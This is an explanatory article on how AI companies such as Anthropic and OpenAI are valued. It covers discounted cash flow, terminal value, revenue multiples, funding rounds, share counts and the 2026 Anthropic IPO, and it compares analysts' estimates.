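# How AI companies are valued: future cash flows, current revenue and the comparison with wages

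## What a valuation measures

A valuation is the amount of money a whole company is judged to be worth at one moment. For a company on a stock exchange, anyone can work it out from the share price. For a private company, it usually comes from the price investors pay when they put in new money. AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build large AI models and sell access to them, have valuations that are very large relative to their yearly sales. In May 2026 a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, while its sales were running at about $47 billion a year, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Much of the argument over these valuations is about what to compare them with, and it is hard to follow without some knowledge of corporate finance.

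### Stocks and flows

Suppose a house sells for $400,000 and rents for $20,000 a year. The price is a stock, an amount at one moment, while the rent is a flow, an amount over a stated period. Dividing the price by the rent gives 20 years, so the price equals twenty years of rent at today's level. This ratio alone doesn't show that the buyer overpaid, because the buyer gets the rent from every future year.

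Economists value houses the same way. Krainer and Wei (2004), in *House Prices and Fundamental Value*, treat a house as worth the sum of its future rents, with later rents counting for less. In their example, the government schedules a military base to close in five years. House prices in the neighboring town fall at once because buyers expect fewer tenants after the closure. Current rents barely change, so the ratio of price to rent drops.

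A high price-to-rent ratio can therefore mean that buyers expect rents to grow, will accept a lower return on their money, or have made a mistake. In US housing data from 1982 to 2003, Krainer and Wei found that most of the movement in the ratio was associated with later returns on houses rather than later growth in rents. A high ratio may therefore not be a good forecast of rent growth.

A company's valuation is a stock, like the house price. Its revenue, its profit and the wages of the workers its product might replace are all flows. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation equaled about 20 years of sales at that month's rate, which happens to match the number of years of rent in the house price. But the landlord keeps most of the rent, while a company has to pay its costs out of sales before its owners get anything.

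### From revenue to free cash flow

Revenue is what customers pay a company over a period, before any costs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

A run rate scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion. Adding it to the figures for the first two quarters in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives actual revenue of a little over $33 billion for the first nine months of the year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is the better guide to its present size, but using it assumes that the recent period will repeat. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, notes that companies typically multiply the latest month by twelve. He also relays a story from the news site Axios about a business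 that spent half a billion dollars in one month on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because it had set no usage limits. Multiplied by twelve, that month's spending would add $6 billion to a run rate.

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, and it can be negative. The textbook chapter *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* works through the case of Tesla Motors, which in 2010 had revenue of $117 million and an operating loss of $81 million, a margin of about −69%. Carmakers worldwide averaged about 10% that year. Revenue growth does not guarantee a better margin. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the same quarter that its revenue reached $17 billion.

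Free cash flow is the cash left in a period after operating costs, taxes and investment. This money could go to the people who financed the company. Free cash flow can be negative even when the company makes a profit. In the sixth year of the chapter's Tesla forecast, the company earns $91 million after tax and invests $353 million in factories, research and other growth, so its free cash flow is −$262 million.

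Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of shares. Tesla had 95.63 million shares at $29 each, so its market capitalisation was about $2.8 billion. An analyst's estimate of worth can differ from the market price; the chapter's own estimate was $15.35 a share. A revenue multiple is a valuation divided by a year's revenue. Analysts also estimate a firm's value by multiplying its revenue by a chosen multiple. *Closure in Valuation*, another textbook chapter, gives the example of a firm with $6 billion of sales and a multiple of 2, which makes it worth $12 billion. The multiple usually comes from the market prices of similar companies, so any error in those prices carries over into the valuation. In 2000 the market was pricing small internet firms at 80 times revenue, and investors who counted on selling at that multiple overestimated what their firms were worth.

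### Discounting

Money due later is worth less than money today, because money today can earn a return in the meantime. At 10% a year, $100 grows to $110 after one year and $121 after two. After ten years it has been multiplied by 1.10 ten times, or by 2.594 in total, and has grown to about $259. Discounting reverses this calculation. A promise of $100 in ten years is worth $100 divided by 2.594, or about $38.55 today, because $38.55 invested now at 10% would grow to $100 by then. Saylor Academy's *Additional Detail on Present and Future Values* gives the general rule that the future value equals the present value times (1 + i)ⁿ, where i is the yearly rate and n is the number of years.

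The rate in this sum is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require for taking on the risk. At 5%, the $100 is worth $61.39 today; at 15%, it is worth $24.72. A common way to set the rate for shares is to start from the return on safe government bonds and add a premium for risk. For Tesla, the textbook used a safe rate of 3.5% and a premium of 5% for the stock market as a whole, then multiplied the premium by 1.5 on the judgement that Tesla was riskier than the average share, which gave 11%. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, estimates that the median rate for listed companies at the start of 2022 was 6% to 7% in dollar terms, and that four fifths of them had rates between about 4.5% and 10%, according to CFA Institute's *Tell Me a Story* (2022).

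A payment that never stops still has a finite value. At a 10% interest rate, $10 a year forever is worth $100, because $100 in an account paying 10% yields $10 every year and never shrinks. The value is the yearly payment divided by the rate. Most of it comes from the earlier payments. Welch calculates in *Stock and Bond Valuation* that $2 a year forever at 10% is worth $20, and that the first fifty payments account for $19.83 of it.

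If the payments grow, the divisor becomes the discount rate minus the growth rate. If the $2 grows by 5% a year, the stream is worth $2 / (0.10 − 0.05), or $40. Growth also shifts value later. In Welch's figures, the first thirty payments are together worth only $30.09 today, so about a quarter of the value lies more than thirty years away. The formula doesn't work if growth equals or exceeds the discount rate, because each payment would then be worth at least as much today as the one before, and the sum would be infinite.

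### The discounted cash flow formula

A discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF, applies this to a whole company. Nobody can forecast every year separately for ever, so the analyst forecasts some years one at a time and covers the rest with the growing-payment rule:

Value = Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + TV / (1 + r)ⁿ

TV = CFₙ₊₁ / (r − g)

CFₜ is the free cash flow in year t, and r is the discount rate. Σ means the sum of the terms for years 1 to n, where n is the last year of the detailed forecast. TV is the terminal value, which is the value at the end of year n of all later cash flows. It must also be discounted by n years to give its value today. CFₙ₊₁ is the cash flow in the first year after the detailed forecast, and g is the rate at which cash flow grows from then on.

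An invented start-up burns $20 million in cash in its first year and $10 million in its second, breaks even in its third, and then produces $20 million in its fourth and $40 million in its fifth. In year six it produces $60 million, and that amount grows by 3% every year after that. Investors require a 10% annual return. The five forecast years are worth only $12 million today, because the early losses cancel most of the later gains. The terminal value, which covers year six onward, is $60 million / (0.10 − 0.03), or $857 million at the end of year five. That is worth $532 million today. The company is therefore worth $544 million, and 98% of that is terminal value.

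| Discount rate (r) | Growth after year five (g) | Terminal value at year five | Terminal value today | Company value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | $857m | $532m | $544m |
| 9% | 3% | $1,000m | $650m | $663m |
| 11% | 3% | $750m | $445m | $456m |
| 10% | 4% | $1,000m | $621m | $633m |
| 10% | 2% | $750m | $466m | $478m |

Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point raises the company's value by 22%, and raising the growth rate by one point raises it by 16%. Together, the two changes raise the value by almost 50%, to $793 million, even though the business plan for the first six years stays the same.

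CFA Institute reports that Damodaran puts the terminal value at 70% to 85% of the total in a typical DCF. He says it can exceed 100% for a young company, as it did in the textbook's valuation of Tesla. The ten forecast years were worth −$1.31 billion in total and the terminal value was worth $2.84 billion in today's money, which left $1.53 billion for the business.

In *Terminal Value*, Damodaran argues that the detailed forecast matters in a DCF of a young company, even though much of the value comes from the distant future. The terminal value starts from the cash flow that the forecast years lead up to, so errors about early growth and margins carry through into it. He also thinks a large terminal value is realistic, since people who buy shares make most of their return from a rising price.

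Nor is the analyst free to choose any g. A company that outgrew the economy for ever would end up larger than the economy, so Damodaran caps g at the economy's growth rate and suggests the safe interest rate as a rough stand-in for it. Growth also costs money. If a company earns a return of R on what it invests, then growing at g takes up a share g/R of its after-tax profit, and only the rest is free cash flow:

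TV = after-tax operating profit × (1 − g/R) / (r − g)

When R equals r, the growth terms cancel and the terminal value is profit divided by r, so faster growth adds nothing. Growth adds value only when the company earns more on its investments than its investors require, and competitors tend to reduce that advantage. The textbook's valuation of Tesla used a long-run discount rate of 6.25% and growth of 3.5%. One more point of growth, starting a decade away, would raise the terminal value by 57% if it required no extra investment. Counting that investment, at the textbook's 10% return, the increase is still 33%.

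### What "expected" means

The cash flows in a DCF are expected cash flows, meaning the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *Uncertainty, Default, and Risk*, Welch uses the example of a coin that pays $1 for heads and $2 for tails. The expected payment is $1.50, although no single toss pays that amount.

A young company's expected value can be very different from its most likely value. A start-up with a 10% chance of being worth $5 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing has an expected value of $500 million, even though it will most likely be worth nothing. An investor who pays $500 million has not predicted success, and the company's failure would not show that the price was foolish. According to *Probabilistic Approaches in Valuation*, this weighted average is the more precise measure, but analysts seldom use it because it requires much more information,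 and many forecast only the most likely case instead. An analyst who did that here would value the start-up at zero, and one who forecast only the case in which it does well would value it at $5 billion.

A valuation needs a separate allowance for failure, because the formula assumes that the company survives. Only 31% of US businesses founded in 1998 survived seven years, and only 25% of those in the information sector, which includes technology. Venture capitalists often allow for this by raising the discount rate to 30% or more. At 30%, a start-up that should sell for $100 million in three years is worth about $45.5 million today. A 10% rate combined with a 61% chance that the sale happens gives nearly the same answer. If the sale is ten years away, however, using 30% instead of 10% is equivalent to assuming a 19% chance that it happens, even if the risk of failure ends after the second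 year. Damodaran calls the discount rate a "blunt instrument" for this purpose and prefers to estimate the chance of failure separately.

People who argue about the price of AI labs use these tools differently. Some forecast the labs' free cash flow, discount it, and accept a price of many times current sales if the forecast supports it. Others trust current revenue and think a price so far above it must be wrong. Another group argues that if AI can do the work of people who earn trillions of dollars a year, the labs should be valued against those wages. And some doubt that anyone can put honest probabilities on the outcomes. If they are right, no forecast can settle what the companies are worth.

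## How investors set the prices of AI labs

All of these views are about prices that investors have already paid. An AI lab first gets a price in private funding rounds, where it sells new shares to a few large investors. If it later lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy the shares and the price changes by the minute.

### Funding rounds

In a funding round, the company and its investors agree on how much money goes in and what share of the company it buys. Dividing the money by the share gives the post-money valuation, the implied value of the whole company including the new cash. Anthropic's May 2026 round brought in $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors got about 6.7% of the company. Without the new cash, its valuation was $900 billion.

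OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sold a larger stake, about 14%. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Top analyst sees ‘opening of the floodgates for the IPO market’*.

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is based on a sale of about a fifteenth of the company, for which investors paid $65 billion. The calculation applies their price to the rest of the company. The figure therefore reflects the opinion of the most willing buyers, since investors who thought the price too high stayed out and had no easy way to bet against a private company.

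SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was worth $800 billion in 2025 by O'Brien's account, and $1.25 trillion after it merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. The second figure is weaker evidence of value than a price set in a funding round, because two companies can agree on a merger price without any new investor paying it.

### The venture method

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them some years later, when the company goes public or a larger one buys it. This sale is called the exit. A fund usually gets no cash before then, so it can skip the yearly forecasts of a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation. To set a price, it needs an estimate of the company's value at exit, a target return, and an allowance for dilution, the fall in its percentage stake as the company issues more shares.

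Highest post-money valuation = exit value × (1 − dilution) / (1 + target return)ⁿ

Here n is the number of years until the exit. Suppose a fund expects an AI lab to be worth $3 trillion in five years, wants a return of 25% a year, and expects later share issues to shrink its stake by 15%. Growth of 25% a year for five years multiplies money by 3.05, so $3 trillion in five years is worth $983 billion now. Taking off 15% for dilution gives a valuation of about $840 billion. A fund that invests $1 billion at that valuation gets 0.12% of the lab, has 0.10% after dilution, and sells it for about $3.05 billion.

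At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, the same $3 trillion exit would return about 21% a year. To earn 25%, the fund would have to expect an exit at about $3.5 trillion. The valuation a fund can accept depends heavily on its target return. For a $3 trillion exit, it could accept up to $1.02 trillion with a 20% target, but only $690 billion with a 30% target. The target usually includes an allowance for the risk of failure.

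Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, describes a similar procedure in private equity, where funds buy whole companies. The buyer chooses a business plan, a way to finance the purchase and a holding period, then calculates the highest price it can pay and still earn its target return. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, considers this rigorous because others can challenge the assumptions and later compare the results with the plan.

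But the exit value is also a price that depends on what other investors will pay in five years. If a fund expects them to pay for revenue, it has good reason to push for revenue now and leave profit for later. According to Damodaran's *The Scaling and Profitability Trade off* (2026), many venture capitalists put growth first, and this tendency has become stronger over the last two decades.

### Shares with special rights

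Post-money valuations count every share at the price of the newest ones, but in many private companies the newest shares come with better terms. Suppose investors pay $100 million for 10% of a start-up, with the right to get their $100 million back before other shareholders get anything. The post-money valuation is $1 billion. If the start-up later sells for $500 million, the new investors get $100 million instead of the $50 million that an ordinary 10% stake would have brought them, and everyone else shares the remaining $400 million. The right to be repaid first made the new shares worth more than the old ones from the start, so the whole company was worth less than $1 billion.

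Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and valued each class of share separately using its terms from legal filings. Reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double. By their estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. These results depend on the probability of bad outcomes in their model.

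Applying that average to Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would be a mistake, because how much a right to get money back adds depends on the terms of the round, and the right is worth most when a company is likely to sell for less than its last valuation. The problem also mostly disappears once a company lists. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares for the public and those for its business partners have the same rights apart from voting and conversion. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special class of share that has no claim on the company's money.

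### The listing

In an initial public offering, or IPO, banks collect orders from investors, and the company then agrees on a price with the banks. Anthropic had too little profit for the banks to base their suggested price on. In August 2026, Wang reported in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that bankers and investors were applying a multiple to the company's projected 2028 revenue, which Anthropic put at $190 billion to $200 billion.

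Investors commonly value fast-growing software companies at a multiple of revenue, but it is less common to use revenue projected two years ahead. Backers of the chipmaker Cerebras had also recently pointed to 2028 revenue, and recent projections for SpaceX went as far as 2029.

At the time, some of Anthropic's investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion, about 10 times its 2028 revenue forecast. The comparison companies had far higher multiples, but these were based on expected revenue for 2026. Wang reports that the software company Palantir was trading at 53 times that revenue, and that SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare were both at 41.6 times. Applying the 41.6 multiple to Anthropic's 2028 forecast would give about $8 trillion, but it would count two years of growth twice, once in the revenue and again in the multiple.

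The choice of revenue figure can matter as much as the choice of multiple. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, calculated that a $2 trillion valuation was about 43 times the $47 billion run rate Anthropic had announced in May. One investor thought that 30 times revenue would be very low for a company growing so fast, and that it would make Anthropic worth $3 trillion. That valuation requires revenue of $100 billion, the low end of the run rate investors expected by the end of the year. At the announced $47 billion, 30 times revenue is $1.4 trillion.

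In November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Orders came to nearly seven times that number, and the company sold more shares than planned, at $83 each (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). That price valued Anthropic at about $1.49 trillion, a quarter less than investors had hoped for in the summer. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, had fallen 13% since early October, and Anthropic had gone back to an operating loss in the third quarter. Either could explain the lower valuation, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

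The public offering raised $93.5 billion, including money for existing holders who sold shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Companies that sell chips or computing power to AI labs may have reasons to invest besides the return on the shares, so their $26 billion is weaker evidence of value than the public's money.

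SpaceX listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $86.2 billion. OpenAI is aiming for $1.25 trillion, according to *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026), but does not plan to list until 2027.

### Two ways to count the shares

On the day Anthropic announced its price range, headlines gave valuations of the company from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). The difference comes mainly from how many shares are counted. The basic count covers existing shares. The fully diluted count adds shares the company may have to issue later, mostly to employees who hold options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (promises of shares if they stay long enough).

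Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares after the listing. At $70 to $78 a share, those would be worth $916 billion to $1.02 trillion. The fully diluted valuation at the top of the range was about $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The larger offering then raised the basic share count to roughly 13.35 billion.

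| Share price | Basic valuation | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $70, bottom of the range | $0.92tn | $1.26tn |
| $78, top of the range | $1.02tn | $1.40tn |
| $83, offer price | $1.11tn | $1.49tn |
| About $97, first day's close | $1.30tn | $1.75tn |
| About $120, December 4 | $1.6tn | $2.2tn |

The shares rose 17% on their first day, November 19, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell the next day. Smith, who had bought some, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion at the IPO and wrote that it had dropped to $1.175 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted and the $1.175 trillion figure is basic, so the difference between them doesn't show that the company lost more than a fifth of its value. The share price was about $88, still above the offer price, and Smith's own fully diluted estimate later in the piece is about $1.6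 trillion.

The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above that price, according to another Fortune article. That is a large swing for a company whose value depends mostly on cash it will earn many years from now. But small changes in the discount rate and the growth rate can move a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation about as far, so the swing doesn't prove that buyers were ignoring future cash flows.

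The fully diluted valuation is usually the better one to compare with forecast profit, because employees who receive shares will own part of that profit. It is also the better one to compare with May's $965 billion, since private valuations usually include options. On that basis, Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and the IPO, and about $118 billion of the increase was new cash. The basic valuation of $1.11 trillion would show little gain since May beyond that cash.

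### Pricing and valuing

Damodaran distinguishes between pricing a company, by looking at what people pay for similar ones, and valuing it, by estimating what its cash flows are worth. An estate agent who looks up recent sales on the same street is pricing a house, while Krainer and Wei's sum of future rents is a valuation.

In an October 2026 post on run rates, which he sums up in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Damodaran argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI at their listings rather than value them, using fashionable measures such as the run rate. These measures are quick to produce but leave room for choice, so two labs could calculate their run rates differently. According to a Reuters columnist quoted by Willison, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two.

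Pricing a share against similar companies takes fewer explicit assumptions than a DCF and draws on the judgement of everyone who trades those companies. It also suits fund managers, whose employers compare them with other managers. But as Damodaran explains in his course slides, this method assumes that the market is right on average and wrong only about particular companies. If the market overvalues the whole group, a share that is cheap compared with similar ones can still be overpriced.

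Whether a lab looks expensive also depends on which companies the investor compares it with and which measure they use. At $2 trillion, Anthropic looked cheaper than Palantir relative to revenue. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) instead compared it with the Nasdaq 100, where the average company traded at 34 times its past year's profit and 25 times its expected profit. At those multiples, a $2 trillion company would need to earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year. Anthropic had forecast its first operating profit, $559 million, for the second quarter.

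AI labs have few close peers, so each one's price affects the others. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, told Gerut that the first lab to list would set the benchmark for the next. Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns part of OpenAI, welcomed the talk of $2 trillion because if investors pay a high price for Anthropic's revenue, they may do the same for OpenAI's. A mistake in valuing one company could then spread to the other, and each price would seem to be evidence for the other.

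### The forecast inside a revenue multiple

A buyer who pays a multiple of 2028 revenue is still betting on cash flows after 2028, even though the multiple looks simpler than a DCF. At the offer price, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was about 7.6 times the midpoint of its 2028 revenue forecast, or about 7 times net of the cash from the listing. Here is one set of assumptions that would justify such a price.

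Revenue reaches $195 billion in 2028 and grows by 34% a year for the next five years. The company spends everything it earns on growth through the end of 2033, so its free cash flow is zero until then. In 2034 revenue grows by 4%, to $876 billion, and after-tax profit is 25% of that, or $219 billion. The company reinvests a fifth of the profit, leaving $175 billion of free cash flow, which then grows by 4% a year. At a 10% discount rate, the terminal value is $175 billion / (0.10 − 0.04), or $2.92 trillion at the end of 2033. That is worth $1.5 trillion when discounted back seven years to the end of 2026.

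| Assumptions | Value at the end of 2026 | Multiple of 2028 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1,499bn | 7.7 |
| After-tax margin of 15%, not 25% | $899bn | 4.6 |
| Growth of 20% a year after 2028, not 34% | $863bn | 4.4 |
| Discount rate of 12%, not 10% | $991bn | 5.1 |
| All three changes | $342bn | 1.8 |

An analyst who values an AI lab using other companies' revenue multiples also assumes that the lab will have similar margins, growth and risk, usually without saying so. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, thinks investors can't yet tell whether Anthropic will become a high-margin software business or something more like a utility, with heavy spending on equipment. In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, he gives this uncertainty as one reason why investors were paying a lower multiple for Anthropic than for listed companies.

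The assumption of zero free cash flow until 2033 could also be too generous. Anthropic's leases and other contracts oblige it to pay about $900 billion for computing and related infrastructure, with some $70 billion of that due within a year, according to Newsday's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If revenue doesn't cover those bills, the company will have to borrow or sell more shares, leaving today's shareholders a smaller part of its future earnings.

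## The view that price should follow forecast cash flows

A share is a claim on the cash a company will pay out in future. A shareholder can profit by selling at a higher price, but the buyer then holds the same claim. Shareholders as a group can receive only what the company pays them or what an acquirer pays for it, and the acquirer is buying the same future cash. So anyone who thinks a share price is too high or too low has a view about that cash, even if they haven't written down a forecast.

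Suppose a supermarket chain has revenue of $50 billion, an after-tax margin of 3% and no growth. It earns $1.5 billion a year, and at a 10% discount rate it is worth $15 billion. Another company has the same revenue today but will earn about $200 billion a year within ten years, so it could be worth a hundred times as much. A valuation based only on current revenue would miss this difference. Anyone who rejects a price of 20 times sales as too high assumes that the company won't grow much or that its costs will use up its revenue, and either assumption could be wrong.

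The same reasoning applies to optimists. AI might do work that now earns people trillions of dollars, yet competition could leave the labs with little profit from it. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, a set of slides from August 2026, Damodaran writes that growth of 80% in the past year would not be nearly enough reason to buy Anthropic at any price. He wants people to judge AI as they would any other business, by the revenue, profit and cash it can deliver over its lifetime.

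Two investors who disagree about a price can use a written forecast to find out whether they differ over revenue, margins or risk.

### Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on October 26, 2026, and two days later Damodaran published a valuation of $1.48 trillion. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), gives his main inputs. According to the report, he compared the prospectus to a kindergartner's report card that a parent has to use to decide how much to put into the college fund.

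The most important input is revenue. Damodaran expects it to approach $1 trillion in 2036, with $1.5 trillion as his best case and $200 billion as his worst. If the fourth quarter of 2026 is like the third, Anthropic's revenue for the year will be about $50 billion. To reach $1 trillion, it would have to grow twentyfold, or by 35% a year for ten years. If Anthropic reaches the $190 billion to $200 billion it has forecast for 2028, revenue would then have to grow by 23% a year for the remaining eight years.

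Damodaran found evidence on both sides in the prospectus. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, and the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude had risen from under a hundred to 1,900. But growth slowed in the third quarter. OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic was short of computing power, and some customers switched to cheaper open models. The five largest customers also accounted for a quarter of revenue.

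He assumes an operating margin of 27.5%, which would turn $1 trillion of revenue into $275 billion of operating profit. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, excluding a $72 billion non-cash accounting charge, on revenue of $16.3 billion. The main reason to expect improvement is that the cost of computing power fell over several quarters from more than 250% of revenue to 48%. If it stayed at 48%, a 27.5% margin would leave 24.5% of revenue for everything else, including staff and marketing.

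Damodaran assumes that every $3 of extra revenue requires $1 of investment, so increasing revenue from $50 billion to $1 trillion would take about $317 billion over ten years. Anthropic has committed to spend far more than that, $900 billion, on computing power and infrastructure, but Damodaran points out that computing power hardly appears in the company's capital spending or on its balance sheet so far. When a company rents computers instead of buying them, the rent is generally an operating cost, which reduces the margin.

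The operating margin and the revenue per dollar invested have to be judged together. At a tax rate of 25%, a 27.5% operating margin is about 20.6% after tax. If each dollar invested brings in $3 of revenue, that dollar adds about 62 cents a year to after-tax profit. Few businesses earn such a return, and it is plausible for Anthropic only if other companies pay for most of the data centers and Anthropic can still pay the rent on them.

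The discount rate is 9.74%, which makes a dollar received in 2036 worth about 39 cents today. In August Damodaran had used 10% for Anthropic, which he described as above-average risk. His reasons include that customers may cut their spending on AI in a recession and that the commitments to pay for computing power could push the company into default. Its credit rating is BB+, one step below investment grade.

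The inputs in the news report don't include a separate chance of failure. If the $1.48 trillion assumes survival, a 10% chance of losing everything would reduce it to $1.33 trillion. The danger is that revenue could fall while bills stay fixed. *Anthropic's Leaked Financials Reflect Fast Growth, but Not a $2 Trillion Valuation* (Rolfes, 2026) examines an earlier draft of the prospectus, which showed $518 billion of computing commitments over roughly a decade. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of these commitments, or would have to pay for them whether or not it used the capacity, while many of its large customers could cut their spending at any time.

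Cash makes an early failure less likely. In *Anthropic: We Maintain Our Fair Value on First Day of Trading*, Khan (2026), an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, put Anthropic's cash at $132 billion before the money from the listing. Khan thinks this cash and the listing money would together probably cover the company's computing commitments even if revenue stopped growing. Those commitments rise steeply in 2027 and 2028, so this judgement is about the next few years, and the chance of failure over a decade could still be substantial.

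### Rebuilding the $1.48 trillion

These inputs leave some choices open. The calculation below fills them with round numbers, which are illustrative and may differ from Damodaran's own.

Anthropic's revenue grows at a steady rate from $50 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2036. Its operating margin rises in equal steps from zero in 2026 to 27.5% in 2031 and then stays there. It pays 25% tax. After 2036 its profit grows by 4% a year, and new investment earns a return of 20%.

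After-tax profit in 2036 is $275 billion × 0.75, or about $206 billion. A year later it is $214.5 billion. To grow by 4% at a 20% return, the company has to reinvest a fifth of its profit, which leaves $171.6 billion of free cash flow. The terminal value is therefore:

$171.6 billion / (0.0974 − 0.04) = $2.99 trillion at the end of 2036

That is worth $1.18 trillion today. The free cash flows of the ten forecast years add only $190 billion, because the company earns little at first and puts much of its later profit into growth. This makes the business worth $1.37 trillion, or $1.48 trillion with the $112 billion of cash reported in the prospectus.

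The result matches Damodaran's to the nearest $10 billion, so his published inputs can produce his answer with ordinary assumptions about what he didn't publish. Other combinations of assumptions would match it too, so he may have made different choices. The terminal value is 80% of the total, which is within the range he considers typical.

### Morningstar's higher estimate

*Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) gave that higher valuation on November 9. The forecast has revenue growing by 47% a year for five years. *3 Key Questions Anthropic IPO Investors Should Ask* (Khan and Hawthorne, 2026) puts forecast revenue at almost $360 billion in 2031.

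Khan expects Anthropic's existing customers to spend more, new ones to join, and Amazon's and Google's cloud services to bring in sales without a matching rise in Anthropic's own sales staff. For the *Fortune* 500 companies that spend more than $100,000 a year on Anthropic's models, that spending is less than 0.1% of their total costs. Nearly half of the *Fortune* 500 are not active customers. Anthropic therefore has room to grow, but that growth is not certain.

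Anthropic announced its price range on November 10. A day later, *Anthropic: We See the Stock as Undervalued in the IPO Pricing Range* (Khan, 2026) compared the forecast with a more optimistic and a more pessimistic case. The revenue figures in the middle column are calculated from Khan's growth rates.

| Case | Yearly growth, 2027–2031 | Revenue in 2031 | Value per share | Value of the company |
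|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 22% | About $140bn | $25 | About $0.5tn |
| Main forecast | 47% | About $360bn | $92 | $1.7tn |
| Optimistic | Over 60% | Over $550bn | $188 | $3.4tn |

In the optimistic case, Anthropic gains customers from rivals such as OpenAI and takes 12% of the world's spending on software and IT services by 2031. In the pessimistic case, its share is 3% because businesses adopt AI slowly and open models compete strongly. By the same arithmetic, the main forecast implies a share of about 8%.

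Revenue is about 50% higher in the optimistic case than in the main forecast, but the company is worth twice as much. The cases with faster growth to 2031 probably also have better margins, or more growth afterwards.

Khan's revenue forecast is close to what Damodaran's requires. A company whose revenue grew at a steady rate from $195 billion in 2028 to $1 trillion in 2036 would have about $360 billion in 2031. So revenue up to 2031 doesn't explain why Morningstar's value is about $220 billion higher. In the calculation above, either lowering the discount rate from 9.74% to about 9.1% or raising the operating margin from 27.5% to about 31.5% would close the gap. Either change would be hard to refute with the information available in 2026.

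Morningstar also argues that Anthropic has some protection from competitors. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Khan (2026) expects the company to earn more on its investments than its cost of capital for the next ten years, mainly because of its research expertise and cost advantages. In the terminal value formula, growth adds value only when returns exceed the cost of capital. If models became interchangeable, Anthropic could be worth much less even if it met the revenue forecast.

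### PitchBook's lower estimate

PitchBook, a data company owned by Morningstar, had taken a stricter view in June. In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, Rolfes (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round, assuming a 12% discount rate and 3% long-run growth.

To estimate the revenue this would require, Rolfes started from the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic was expected to spend 56 cents on computing power for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, which Rolfes took to mean a gross margin of about 44%. A gross margin of 40% to 50% could support a free cash flow margin of 30% to 35% once the business matured. At that free cash flow margin, the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in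 2030.

| PitchBook's case | Gross margin | Free cash flow margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | 15–20% | $150–200bn | $180–290bn |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350bn | $550–875bn |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500bn | $1.15–1.65tn |

A short calculation closely reproduces these values. It increases 2030 free cash flow by 3%, divides the result by 0.09 (the 12% discount rate minus 3% growth), and discounts that figure by four years. With free cash flow of $120 billion, this gives a value of only about $873 billion. A value of $965 billion requires free cash flow of about $133 billion, which means revenue of roughly $380 billion to $440 billion. The lower end of Rolfes's range is therefore slightly too low to justify the price.

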